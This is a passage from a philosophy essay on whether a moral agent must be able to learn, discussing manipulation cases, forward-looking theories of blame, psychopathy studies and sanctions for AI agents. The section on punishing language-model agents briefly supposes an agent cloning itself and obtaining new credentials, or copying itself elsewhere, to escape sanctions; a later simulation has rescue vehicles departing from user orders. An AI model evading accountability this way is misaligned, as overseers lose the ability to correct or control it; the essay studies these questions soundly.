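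Hew cannot reply that the person's responsibility fades as the chain grows, because he rejects that idea. Suppose a person builds a machine that builds a machine, and so on for a thousand generations, and the last one builds a mousetrap. The person might have made the same mousetrap by hand, so Hew sees no reason to credit the mousetrap with any responsibility or to excuse the person. He allows an exception where later machines rewrite earlier ones until the rules no longer resemble those the person supplied.

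Resemblance is a different test from the regress. It comes in degrees, and an ordinary learner may do well on it. Nothing in MENACE's original instructions resembles a preference for the corner. The instructions for adjusting beads do survive, but people seem to keep their learning procedures too, so Hew has to explain why the survival of such a procedure matters so much.

### Why people pass the test

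Hew briefly proposes that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so the chain of suppliers leads straight back to her. He gives no independent argument for this. He wants the test to agree with the ordinary view that such adults can be moral agents.

An obvious objection is that people did not choose their learning mechanisms either. Hew's division of a machine also applies to the nurse who began checking for allergies after a patient died. Her habits changed, and processes in her brain that she did not design and cannot replace changed them. She can improve how she learns by keeping a diary of her mistakes or asking a colleague for criticism, but the abilities she uses to do this also came from her genes and upbringing. Hew does not count a machine's rules as its own merely because it can adjust how it learns. If he counts the nurse's habits as her own for that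 reason, he is applying a different standard to her.

He could exempt the nurse more convincingly by tracing where her brain got its way of learning. That leads back to natural selection, so at least one of her chains never ends in an outside human who wrote the rules, and she passes without any special stipulation.

But on this defence, a bacterium with fixed rules also passes, because natural selection supplied its rules too, while a machine that engineers built by copying the nurse's learning mechanism exactly would fail. The result then depends on whether the rules ultimately come from a person, rather than on learning. It would take a further argument to show that this origin matters for moral agency.

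Hew reports another approach, proposed by Matheson, in which an artificial system can be responsible if its programming is weak, meaning that the system can overcome it. This standard can apply to people as well as machines, since it does not matter who did the programming. For example, a child whose parents taught her to despise foreigners may come to reject that teaching.

MENACE fails this standard because it can learn better ways of winning but cannot revise the aim of winning, since the operator's instructions define success. The hospital thermostat likewise learns which temperature helps patients recover but never reconsiders whether recovery is the right aim. If learning can make a system's rules its own, it probably has to extend to the system's aims, which adaptability as Floridi and Sanders define it does not require.

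### Dretske on learning and meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason for thinking that learning matters. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked how the meaning of something inside a body or machine could help explain what that body or machine does. Meaning can be present without making a difference. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever her words meant.

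On Dretske's account, an internal state gets its meaning from what it indicates, roughly as the height of mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. That meaning explains behaviour only if the state came to cause the behaviour *because* of what it indicates. He argued that this happens through learning.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip controls the switch because its bending indicates the temperature. But that fact mattered only because an engineer knew it and wanted warm rooms, so the reason for connecting the strip to the switch is the engineer's.

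Instinct is a harder case. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. Today's moths have the wiring for this because ancestors that had it escaped more often. But Dretske held that this is a fact about how the population came to have the wiring. An individual moth inherits it and would dive even if nothing in its own life had ever connected the sound with bats.

A bird that eats an orange butterfly and gets sick avoids orange butterflies from then on. The brain state that indicates such a butterfly now causes the bird to turn away, because of what that state indicated when the bird got sick. The bird learned this connection rather than inheriting it or having an engineer build it in. What the state means to the bird partly explains what the bird does.

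This is probably the best argument for step 2, because it makes clear what it means for a rule to be the system's own. If a programmer writes an email filter to discard any message containing a certain phrase, the rule comes from what the programmer knew about spam, whereas a filter that learns to discard those messages gets the rule from its own record of what its user rejected.

Even so, the argument falls well short of establishing moral agency, because it concerns what it takes to act for reasons at all, and the bird has no moral reasons. The filter's learning also still depends on an engineer, who arranged for it to change whenever its user rejects a message and knew what a rejection indicates. Sickness changes the bird naturally, without an engineer having arranged it. As with Hew's regress, the comparison between animals and machines then depends on who set up the learning.

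Suppose we copy the learned filter's settings into a second filter that has never processed a message. The two will treat every future message alike as long as their settings stay the same. On Dretske's account, only the first filter's states have a role that its own learning gave them. The filters differ only in their pasts, and some philosophers doubt that the past can matter in this way when everything in the present is the same.

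### Agents with no past

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to carry on with his work. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, because it has no history of interacting with the things its words seem to be about. Dretske's account supports the same conclusion, since Swampman has learned nothing.

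In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) asks what such cases imply for praise and blame. His example is Athena, who comes into existence by magic with an adult's beliefs, desires and values. On Davidson's view, which Mele regards as controversial, she has no thoughts at first and so cannot yet act. Mele argues that if Athena is possible, she could be morally responsible for the first thing she does, in which case responsibility does not require a history of action.

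Mele also describes "minutelings". Technicians grow a human body that has never been conscious, give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories, and then make it conscious for at most a minute. In that time, the minuteling faces a serious moral decision. Davidson's doubts about thought do not apply, because its mind derives from a real person's. Mele declines to say whether it is responsible for what it decides.

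Mele uses these cases to distinguish two kinds of historical condition on responsibility. A positive condition requires an agent to have a certain kind of past, which rules out responsibility for a first action. A negative condition requires only that the agent lack a certain kind of past, such as one that includes recent brainwashing, and Athena meets it by having no past. Mele defends a negative condition and sees no good reason yet to add a positive one.

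The argument that learning makes rules one's own appears to require that the agent has actually revised its rules, whereas adaptability is only the ability to revise them. Athena has that ability from the start, and Mele stipulates that she can shed any of her values, but she has not yet used it. If she can be a moral agent at her first moment, then having learned is unnecessary, though the ability to learn might still be necessary. Instant agents therefore count against Dretske's kind of argument more than against Floridi and Sanders's definition.

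The evidence here consists of reactions to very strange stories, and Mele admits that these reactions settle little. He suggests that the cases are hard to judge partly because an instant agent is like a small child performing a first responsible act, yet in the stories it does things like commit a gruesome murder.

Intuitions about responsibility are firmer when someone already has a past. In one of Mele's examples, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Intuitively, she is not responsible. She can still learn, so the reason seems to be that she had no part in changing her values.

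Mele applies the same thought to Mickey, a pleasant little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions. Manipulators give him a nasty child's values, and he gleefully does something unkind. Mickey was not responsible for his earlier values, but he had learned from some of the consequences of his behaviour and changed it accordingly, which gave him a little control over what he valued. Mele counts this among the reasons blaming him would be unfair.

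Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, disagrees about a similar pair of children. He argues that whatever values the children start with are "just dumb luck", so how they acquired those values does not affect whether they are slightly responsible for acting on them. If he is right, early learning does not yet make a child's values the child's own in any sense that matters for responsibility.

### Agents that somebody designed

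Manipulation seems to undermine responsibility, and some philosophers think that designing a machine amounts to manipulating it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* quotes, as an objection to answer, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument that robots cannot be responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values. Hakli and Mäkelä add that robots are "not able to shed their preprogrammed attitudes". This addition matters because a robot that could learn to shed those attitudes would not fit the description. Its attitudes would still have started with an engineer, but a child's attitudes also start with its parents.

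Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, explains more precisely how design can undermine responsibility. Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can only do things that hurt Z, but doesn't interfere with Y's desires. Y may still be responsible if he chooses to hurt Z, because he may genuinely want to. If X instead plants the desire to hurt Z and makes every other choice inconceivable to Y, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks machine design resembles the second case, because it shapes what the machine seeks as well as what it can do. But he allows that a sufficiently weak, high-level design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible.

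On this view, learning would help only if it reduced the designer's control over the machine's goals. A delivery robot that learns better routes, for example, still has the goal its designer gave it.

#### Ernie and Bernie

In the clearest test cases, somebody designs a person who then grows up normally. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* sets out Mele's best-known example. Diana, a goddess, knows the complete state of the universe and its deterministic laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, who will then bring it about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that he was conceived in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for the action, or is less responsible than Bernie.

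Derk Pereboom describes a similar case without a goddess. Neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and years later this leads him to kill. Pereboom argues that it does not matter whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing.

*Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* distinguishes two kinds of reply to such cases. A hard-line reply holds that the victim of manipulation is still responsible, while a soft-line reply accepts that he is not and tries to explain how he differs from an ordinary person. Harry Frankfurt takes the hard line because he thinks responsibility depends on the kind of person someone is now, not on how he became that way.

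| Agent | Can learn? | Has already learned? | Did someone design it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ernie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Athena | Yes | No | No |
| Minuteling | Yes, for a minute | No | Yes, by copying a person |

Everyone in this table can learn, so the ability to learn cannot explain why people judge them differently. A history of learning also cannot explain the difference between Ernie and Bernie, since both have spent thirty years learning from experience.

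Ernie's case is a problem for the claim that learning makes an agent's rules its own. Anyone who thinks he is not responsible must accept that thirty years of learning did not free him from Diana's influence. But if he is responsible because of what he is now like, there is no evident reason to care whether he became that way by learning.

Our reactions to Diana's case may depend on her foresight, and no engineer can predict a machine's behaviour for thirty years. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) compares her with the developers of neural networks, who cannot foresee all of their networks' behaviour, to examine who is to blame for what the networks do. But the developers' lack of foresight would not by itself make a network's rules its own.

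#### Can anyone design a responsible agent?

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, looks for a difference between designed agents and ordinary people that would justify the soft-line reply. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not responsible for an action whose causal source is *another agent's* action. The causal source is whatever has the strongest and most reliable connection with the action. If a woman decides to travel home, her decision is normally the source, because she would have stayed had she decided otherwise. If a kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided, the source is the kidnapper.

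Parents influence their children, but on this account they are seldom the source of most of what their children later do, because evolution, chance and the children's own reasoning also shape it. Such other influences matter little for a machine. If conditions had been different, its designer would have built it differently so that it still served the same purpose. Gudmunsen concludes that all existing designed systems fail the condition, including those that learn by the usual methods.

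Under this principle, it matters a great deal whether an influence is an agent. Suppose a natural electrical field gave a woman the same new values that a manipulator might have given her. Gudmunsen accepts that this would not undermine her autonomy, whereas Mele thinks it would. John Martin Fischer also finds it unclear why an agent with no relevant intentions should make a difference.

Even if the principle is sound, the conclusion about learning machines is open to question, because it is partly an empirical claim. One could give copies of the same email filter to a hundred users and see how far the filters diverged, then change the designer's code and see how much that altered them. If the users' habits mattered more, the designer would not be the source of how a filter treated a particular message. The user might be, though, in which case the filter's rules would still not be its own.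 But the thermostat that learned from patients' recoveries might be the source of at least its choice of temperature.

In that case, learning would help a machine by weakening its designer's influence. Chance can do the same. Gudmunsen accepts that random influences do not undermine autonomy, but doubts that anyone could make a coherent agent by generating its desires at random. Gudmunsen prefers to let artificial agents evolve, though even then a careless designer might remain the source of what they do. On this account, learning is one of several ways for a system to become independent of its maker and has no special moral importance.

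Both kinds of reply allow that engineers could design a responsible agent, and neither requires the agent to have learned its rules. On the hard-line reply, engineers would have to give the agent the right capacities, and its origin would not matter. On Gudmunsen's soft-line reply, they would also have to ensure that they were no longer the source of its actions.

Learning matters more in Fischer's position. According to Gudmunsen, Fischer thinks that an adult is not responsible if manipulators override the values he already has, but that Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed from the start, can be responsible because he had no earlier values to override. Experience is one of the main ways people acquire values that a manipulator could override. The same might be true of a machine that had formed its own aims before a technician erased them, but anyone who describes it that way is already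 treating it as an agent.

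## Whether a moral agent must be able to learn from praise and blame

To ask whose rules a machine follows is to ask about its past. Another argument for the learning criterion is about the future. When a senior nurse blames a junior one for not checking a patient's allergies, part of the point is that he should check next time. Nobody blames a leaking tap, because it would go on leaking. In steps:

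1. What justifies praise and blame is their effect on later conduct.
2. Praise and blame can affect the later conduct only of something that can learn.
3. Therefore something that cannot learn is not a fitting target of praise or blame.
4. A moral agent must be a fitting target of praise or blame.
5. Therefore a moral agent must be able to learn.

Floridi rejects step 4 because he thinks something can be a moral agent without being responsible. The argument is meant for people who hold the more usual view that moral agents are open to praise and blame. It supports the ability to learn only as a necessary condition of moral agency, since a moral agent may need other abilities as well.

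### Blame as education

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, gave a classic statement of step 1 in his *Problems of Ethics* (1930). Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will*, explains that Schlick thought revenge was a barbaric reason to punish anyone. He saw punishment as education that gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. On this view, asking who is responsible for an act means asking whose motives punishment would have to influence.

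This view fits several ordinary judgements. If a robber forces a bank clerk at gunpoint to open the safe, we blame the robber, because his motives are the ones that need to change. Schlick thought we are reluctant to punish people with severe mental disabilities because threats and promises would not change what they do. If a man inherited his violent temper from his great-grandmother, we do not blame her for what he does, because she can no longer be punished.

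Smart (1961), in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, used the example of Tommy, a schoolboy who has not done his homework. Threatening Tommy might help if he was lazy but will not help if the work was too hard for him, so his teacher has a reason to blame him for laziness but not for lack of ability. Smart also distinguished blaming from grading, since a teacher can grade Tommy's arithmetic as poor, much as a greengrocer grades apples, without holding him responsible for it.

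That distinction is useful for machines. When Floridi and Sanders measure an email filter by its errors, they are grading it, not blaming it.

### The dog that stole the chops

Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, tested Schlick's account against the way people assign responsibility. He imagined a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well stop it from doing so again. If responsibility depended only on whether punishment can improve someone's motives, the dog would be morally responsible, but we do not hold it responsible.

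Campbell thought we excuse a dog that takes chops because we believe it could not have acted otherwise, whereas human choices can break the chain of cause and effect. One can agree that the dog should be excused but give a different reason. The dog may learn that taking chops leads to a scolding without having any idea that the chops belong to someone or that theft is wrong.

The example of the dog is a problem for Schlick, who treats susceptibility to punishment as sufficient for responsibility, and for anyone who appeals to blame to defend the sufficiency version of the learning criterion. It does not refute the five steps, which do not include the claim that everything that can learn is a fitting target of blame.

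Campbell's other examples are aimed more directly at step 1. Historians blame people who died centuries ago and can learn nothing from it. We make allowances for a criminal who had a terrible childhood, although he may be as easy to influence as anyone else. And if a sincere but muddled man's sense of duty leads him to endanger the public, we might want to change his motives without thinking he deserves blame.

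Bonicalzi defends Schlick's account of blaming the dead, arguing that it requires only that we could in theory identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together. Campbell had considered a similar reply, that punishment need only be able to influence the wrongdoer in principle. He objected that this abandons Schlick's main idea, that responsibility matters because it helps us control future conduct. The reply explains why a dead tyrant is a better candidate for blame than a dead insect, but not what anyone achieves by blaming him now.

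### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson thought that theories like Schlick's are wrong about what blame is. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he described an "optimist" who believes responsibility is compatible with determinism and justifies blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour. Strawson replied that this usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it.

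If someone steps on your hand by accident, it hurts as much as if he had done it out of malice, but you resent it only if it was malicious. You resent him for the attitude he showed towards you. You may hope that your resentment teaches him something, but resenting him would not be a mistake even if you knew he would never learn from it.

Suppose a hospital manager discovers that blaming an innocent nurse for a missed allergy check would improve the ward's safety more than blaming the guilty one. This gives her a reason to pretend that the innocent nurse was at fault, but it does not make him blameworthy. The guilty nurse remains blameworthy even if she retires the next day.

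Strawson contrasted resentment and gratitude with what he called the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude towards very young children and some people with severe mental illness, partly because we do not regard them as fully responsible. If he is right, someone who uses blame purely as a training signal is not treating its target as a responsible agent.

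Desert theorists also reject step 1. They hold that a wrongdoer deserves blame for what he did, whatever the blame achieves. On their view, one of Mele's minutelings could deserve blame for its only decision, even though it would not exist long enough to learn from the blame. Some philosophers, including Pereboom, deny that people deserve blame in this sense. He and Gregg Caruso defend responses to wrongdoing that aim at reconciliation, safety and the offender's return to society.

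According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly everyone who writes about what a person must know to be morally responsible takes the backward-looking view that praise and blame are appropriate only as responses to what someone is like or has done. The five steps therefore start from a minority position.

### Justifying the practice instead of the act

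Defenders of forward-looking theories have a good reply to Strawson, which is that a practice can exist for the sake of its effects even if its participants attend only to the past. An examiner should mark a script by what the student wrote and not raise the mark to encourage him, but the university may hold examinations because they make students study. Likewise, the nurse's colleagues can blame her for what she did, while the practice of blame is justified because it makes people more careful.

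A judgement of guilt may concern only the past, but Ross (1975) argued in *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment* that the conditions under which a moral or legal system finds someone guilty are adapted to the practical effects of doing so.

Manuel Vargas developed this approach in *Building Better Beings* (2013), but his theory differs from Schlick's. He thinks praise and blame should produce people who recognise moral considerations and act on them, not just better behaviour. He justifies the practice as a whole, so a particular act of blame can be fitting even if it changes nobody. The target of blame must already be able, in the circumstances, to recognise and respond to the relevant moral considerations. The dog fails this condition, so Vargas need not count it as responsible, but an incorrigible fraudster who fully understands what is wrong with fraud meets it.

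Victoria McGeer added an account of how blame changes people. In her view, blaming people also addresses them as able to understand the complaint, answer it and do better. Their sensitivity to moral reasons depends on others continuing to treat them this way. For example, a parent who asks a child how her brother felt when she broke his toy is treating her as slightly more responsible than she yet is, which helps her become more responsible.

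These refinements make the forward-looking approach defensible but weaken its support for a learning requirement. If Vargas is right, the practice of praise and blame needs a population in which most people can learn, but it can include someone who understands moral reasons and cannot learn, such as a person with severe amnesia. Blaming him could still teach others. McGeer's theory requires more of the individual, who must be open to what other people say to him, but he can be open in this way without learning. For example, a nurse who stops halfway through an injection because a colleague objects has responded to a reason, but she may not have changed any of her general rules.

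### People who learn poorly from punishment

If step 3 were right, it would not be fitting to blame people who cannot learn from punishment. Psychologists have studied the people who come closest to this mainly among prisoners with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, lack of remorse and impulsive antisocial behaviour.

In an experiment Schmauk published in 1970, the penalty for a mistake was an electric shock, the loss of a quarter from a pile of forty, or the experimenter saying "wrong". Participants with psychopathic traits were worse than the comparison group at learning to avoid mistakes punished by a shock or the word "wrong", but they learned well when mistakes cost them money.

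Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) studied *passive avoidance*, which means learning not to do something that leads to punishment. They showed prisoners a series of two-digit numbers. Pressing a button won money for some numbers and lost it for others, and the prisoners had to learn which were which by trial and error. Those with psychopathy pressed for losing numbers more often than the other prisoners. But when Newman and Kosson removed the rewards, so that the only aim was to avoid losing money, the two groups did about equally well.

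A card game experiment gave a similar result. Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) let prisoners play for money and stop whenever they liked. The chance of winning started at 90% and fell by ten percentage points after every ten cards, so the best strategy was to stop about halfway through. Prisoners with psychopathy played longer and lost more than the others. They did much better when they had to wait five seconds before the next card and could see a running record of their results.

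These results suggest difficulty noticing punishment while pursuing a reward, not a general inability to learn from it. Later work complicates this. James Blair and colleagues (2004) varied the amounts at stake and found that people with psychopathy adjusted their choices to the size of the reward but not of the punishment. Sarah Gregory and colleagues (2015) scanned 12 violent offenders with psychopathy, 20 without it and 18 men who were not offenders, during a task in which the correct answer changed without warning. After punished errors, the offenders with psychopathy showed more activity than the others in brain regions including the anterior insula. Their brains evidently registered the punishment, though perhaps in an unusual way.

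This is limited evidence about blame. The groups were small, the participants were mostly male prisoners, and most of the punishments were small losses of money. Only the word "wrong" in Schmauk's study resembles blame, and a single word from a stranger in a laboratory is a weak form of blame.

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopathy reduces responsibility, but their dispute is mostly about moral understanding. Neil Levy argues that psychopathy does reduce responsibility, because people with it do not properly understand the difference between a moral wrong, such as hitting another child, and a breach of convention, such as talking in class. Matthew Talbert replies that someone who shows contempt for his victims can deserve blame even if he cannot see why what he did was wrong.

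Neither position depends much on how well people do at passive avoidance. Levy would have the same reason to excuse a man who learned from every fine but never saw anything wrong with cruelty. And if a man understood exactly why cruelty is wrong but kept losing at Newman's card game, his losses would hardly excuse him for being cruel. Learning from punishment therefore seems to be at most a rough sign of the abilities that matter, which fits the evidential version of the criterion.

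### Whether punishment can reach a language-model agent

*Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, a preprint by Hu and Rong, researchers at Oxford and New York University Shanghai, applies an argument close to Schlick's to AI agents built on language models. They hold that a sanction makes a system accountable only if it durably changes whatever produces the system's behaviour, a condition they call *consequence reception*. By "pain" they mean a corrective signal that has this effect, and they take no position on whether a machine could suffer.

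They argue that knowing about a consequence is not enough. In a 1994 gambling experiment, patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could describe the risks they were taking but kept making harmful choices. A language model could similarly produce an accurate account of why it was at fault and then do the same thing again.

Hu and Rong say that a system can receive a sanction only if it has all of the following:

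- **A boundary.** There is a definite thing that the sanction is supposed to affect.
- **A locus of accumulation.** The effects of sanctions build up in something that lasts.
- **Consolidation.** A temporary trace of the sanction becomes a durable change.
- **Substrate response.** That change alters what the system goes on to do.

They argue that current language-model agents meet none of these conditions. People can copy, reset and recombine an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory. Its weights stay the same after deployment, so telling it about a punishment only adds text to its input. If someone deletes the text, the punishment has no further effect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent facing a sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company may start another one to escape its debts.

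Blame can have a lasting effect on an agent even if its weights never change. Suppose the agent records a complaint in a file and reads the file before every later task. The complaint will affect its conduct for as long as the file exists. Someone could delete the file, but an injury can also erase a person's memories, and we do not conclude that the person had never learned anything.

Hu and Rong also claim that every major theory of punishment presupposes something that registers a sanction and changes in response, but their own analysis supports a weaker claim. They say that rehabilitation requires all of their conditions, which seems right, since it aims to change the offender. But they allow that incapacitation, which prevents an offender from acting, can work with little consolidation. They say retribution requires at minimum a boundary and a locus, so that the right thing bears the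 punishment. Neither incapacitation nor retribution plainly requires the offender to learn.

#### Deterrence by a fixed rule

Deterrence can also work without learning, although Hu and Rong say that it needs all of their conditions. They refer to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which potential offenders weigh what they might gain against the punishment they might receive. In a simple version, an agent breaks a law only if

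*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the probability of punishment and *F* is the fine. Suppose an engineer builds this rule into a trading program. An illegal trade would earn £500, the chance of a fine is 10%, and the fine is £2,000. The expected fine is £200, so the program makes the trade. If the regulator raises the fine to £10,000, the expected fine becomes £1,000 and the program stops. Its input has changed, but its rule has not.

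This is a counterexample to step 2, at least for punishment and the threat of blame. Schlick is reluctant to punish people whom threats cannot influence, which shows that sensitivity to incentives matters in his theory, but a system can be sensitive to incentives without being adaptable. Blame after the act, by contrast, can affect the target's later conduct only if it leaves some trace. Even then, the trace might be an entry in a list that a fixed rule uses, like an email filter's list of blocked senders.

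The point also matters for proposals to punish AI systems by law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, argues that the law will need to hold AI agents themselves accountable, because incentives for their human users will often not be enough. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. Hu and Rong object that a fine would take money from the corporation without updating the AI systems inside it.

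But if those systems need the corporation's resources to achieve their goals, the prospect of losing them could influence the systems without any update. Hu and Rong's better objection is that the systems may not care whether the corporation survives. An AI system that could copy itself elsewhere might have little to lose. The threat would then fail because of the system's aims and opportunities, and an ability to learn would not by itself make it work.

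### Reasons to blame an AI system

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that people have some reason to blame AI systems even if the systems cannot learn from blame. They limit this claim to systems that have states that work like beliefs and goals, and that act on their surroundings in light of those states. They call the reason *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it.

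Altehenger and Menges begin with what blame does for people. They do not rely on retribution, because they doubt that it is valuable and doubt that blame could harm an AI system. One function they discuss is changing behaviour. They think an AI system that could learn from blame might respond better than many people do, because it would not suffer from weakness of will and, if its designers did their job well, would not retaliate by blaming someone else.

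Blame has several other functions that do not require its target to change. Suppose a self-driving car puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who blames the car can protest this ranking, show that she cares about safety, express solidarity with anyone the car has hurt, and start a conversation about how cars should behave. People condemn dead slaveholders for similar reasons. People can also use blame to manage a relationship, as when users stop relying on a system that has let them down.

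If this is right, step 3 does not follow even from a forward-looking theory, because blame can have good effects on people other than its target. But the comparison with the dead also shows that these functions are little evidence that the car is a moral agent. Slaveholders were moral agents when they acted, and we know this without considering what anyone gains by condemning them now. A protest against a car with a fixed program could do pedestrians just as much good even if the car, like a thermostat, were not a moral agent.

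Altehenger and Menges recognise this gap, and argue only that it makes sense to blame an AI system, not that the system is blameworthy. They add that blaming people who are not blameworthy is usually unfair because it hurts them, and that this worry does not arise if an AI system cannot be hurt. Blaming the system might still distract from a company that deserves blame, and they accept that this could be a good reason not to blame the system.

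The phrase "fitting target" in steps 3 and 4 can therefore mean two things. If it means something that is useful to blame, step 4 is implausible, because something isn't a moral agent just because blaming it is useful to bystanders. If it means something that deserves blame, step 3 needs a reason to think that only learners can deserve it, and the effects of blame are not such a reason.

### Who does the correcting

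Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could change an AI system. The system might learn from complaints itself, or pass them to a human supervisor who reprograms it. They count both as fulfilling blame's function of changing behaviour, but the system itself learns only in the first case, which matters for the learning criterion.

Suppose an email filter discards an important letter. The user might mark the letter as wanted, and the filter would adjust how it treats similar messages. Or the user might complain to the manufacturer, and an engineer would rewrite the rule. The filter may end up behaving the same way in both cases, but in the second the complaint persuaded the engineer, who then changed the filter. By Schlick's test, it was the engineer's motives that the complaint had to influence. A developer's retraining of a language model after public criticism can resemble the second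 case in this respect.

Floridi and Sanders's sanctions for artificial agents do not depend on this distinction, since moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* does not require responsibility. They suggest that people could censure a harmful program in ways that correspond to how societies censure human beings:

| Sanction for an artificial agent | Human counterpart | Must the agent learn? |
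|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and modification | Mild social censure | Only if it modifies itself |
| Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Isolation | No |
| Deletion without a backup | Capital punishment | No |

The last column, which Floridi and Sanders did not include, shows how little the sanctions have to do with learning. They compare the sanctions to the options in anti-virus software, which can repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. None of these options requires the file to learn. Isolation and deletion protect others from an agent whether or not it can improve, just as fencing off a dangerous cliff protects walkers.

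Modifying a program is less like censuring a person than the table suggests. Social censure usually gives a person a reason to change and leaves her to make the change. An engineer can edit a program's rules without giving the program a reason to change. If someone altered a nurse's brain so that she always checked for allergies, we would not say she had accepted criticism.

Systems that correct themselves have practical advantages, but these are not reasons to regard them as moral agents. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that organisations often respond to one failure by imposing extra checks on everyone, and calls for ways to direct improvements at the agents shown to need them. A program that learned from complaints about its own work would be one way to do this.

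Self-correction also does not remove the problem of Campbell's dog. A filter that adjusts itself whenever its user objects will do so just as readily when the objection is unfair. The dog, too, may learn to stay out of the kitchen if its master scolds it for something the cat did. A nurse whose manager blames her for a colleague's mistake can point out that she was not on duty. She may also accept a complaint that nobody can enforce, because she sees that it is justified. A machine's ability to tell fair criticism from unfair criticism in this way would be much better evidence of responsibility than how quickly criticism changed its behaviour.

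## Whether an agent with fixed rules could be a moral agent

A nurse could see that a complaint was unfair, and explain why, even if she would forget the conversation by evening. This suggests that something might respond to moral reasons without being able to learn from them. A moral agent of that kind would be a counterexample to the claim that a moral agent must be able to learn.

### The argument from new situations

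One reason to doubt that a moral agent could have fixed rules is that life keeps producing cases nobody planned for. In steps:

1. No fixed stock of rules covers every situation that matters morally.
2. Any agent that acts for long enough will therefore meet situations its present rules do not cover.
3. A moral agent must be able to cope with at least some of them.
4. It can do so only by revising its rules.
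5. Therefore a moral agent must be able to revise its rules.

People who argue that a moral agent must be able to learn usually cite Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people come to know through experience. He also thought that general laws go wrong in cases the lawmaker did not foresee. He compared a good judge's correction of the law to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

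Neither remark quite supports step 4. The first is about how people become practically wise, and someone who is already wise might stay wise without learning anything more. The second fits a general ability better than a revised rule, since the builders used the same ruler on every stone.

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, argues more directly that a moral agent has to learn. Learning is one of DeBaets's four requirements, along with a body, empathy and an orientation towards the good. Learning here means adapting "the decision processes themselves", not just collecting data. A simple robot might learn to follow its rules better, while a more advanced one would rewrite them. DeBaets calls a machine that only follows rules "a slave to programming", because a moral agent must be able to act when its rules conflict and sometimes to set them aside. For example, a robot bound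 by Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey human beings could not follow that law if two people gave it contrary orders.

A moral agent needs some way to handle conflicts between its rules, but it could be built with one. For example, an engineer could add a rule that when two orders conflict, the robot should follow the one that does less harm. DeBaets's example of a machine that is not a moral agent breaks down when its rules conflict, but a machine with fixed rules need not break down.

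A bigger problem for step 4 is that learning from results helps only with later cases. Suppose a patient's brother asks a nurse to hide her diagnosis from her, and the nurse has never had a request like this. The nurse has to answer with the dispositions he already has. If he answers well, those dispositions were good enough for a new case. If he answers badly, whatever he learns will come too late for this patient. He may change one of his rules while he thinks it over, but then he already had some way of telling that the rule needed changing.

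In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant argued that if we needed a further rule to apply each rule, we would need endless rules. He concluded that people need judgement, which he thought they could practise but not be taught. Semler reports a related argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally because morality cannot be reduced to a code.

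If these arguments succeed, they count against learned rules as much as fixed ones, because an agent has to apply learned rules too. They suggest that moral agency takes more than rules. But an agent's capacity for judgement might also be fixed.

### Rescue vehicles that depart from their orders

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, show how a machine with fixed rules can respond to new facts. They simulated a rescue vehicle whose user sends it to fetch a particular victim before a deadline. On the way, it may come across other victims or have to choose whether to cross hazard zones, which it is not supposed to enter. The vehicle departs from its orders through what they call repair. As it carries out its list of tasks, it applies built-in tests, which never change, to its circumstances and revises the list if the results require it.

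The experiment compared five designs on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims. The last column of the table gives results from a version in which crossing a hazard broke a rule but took no extra time.

| Design | Helps other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
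| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

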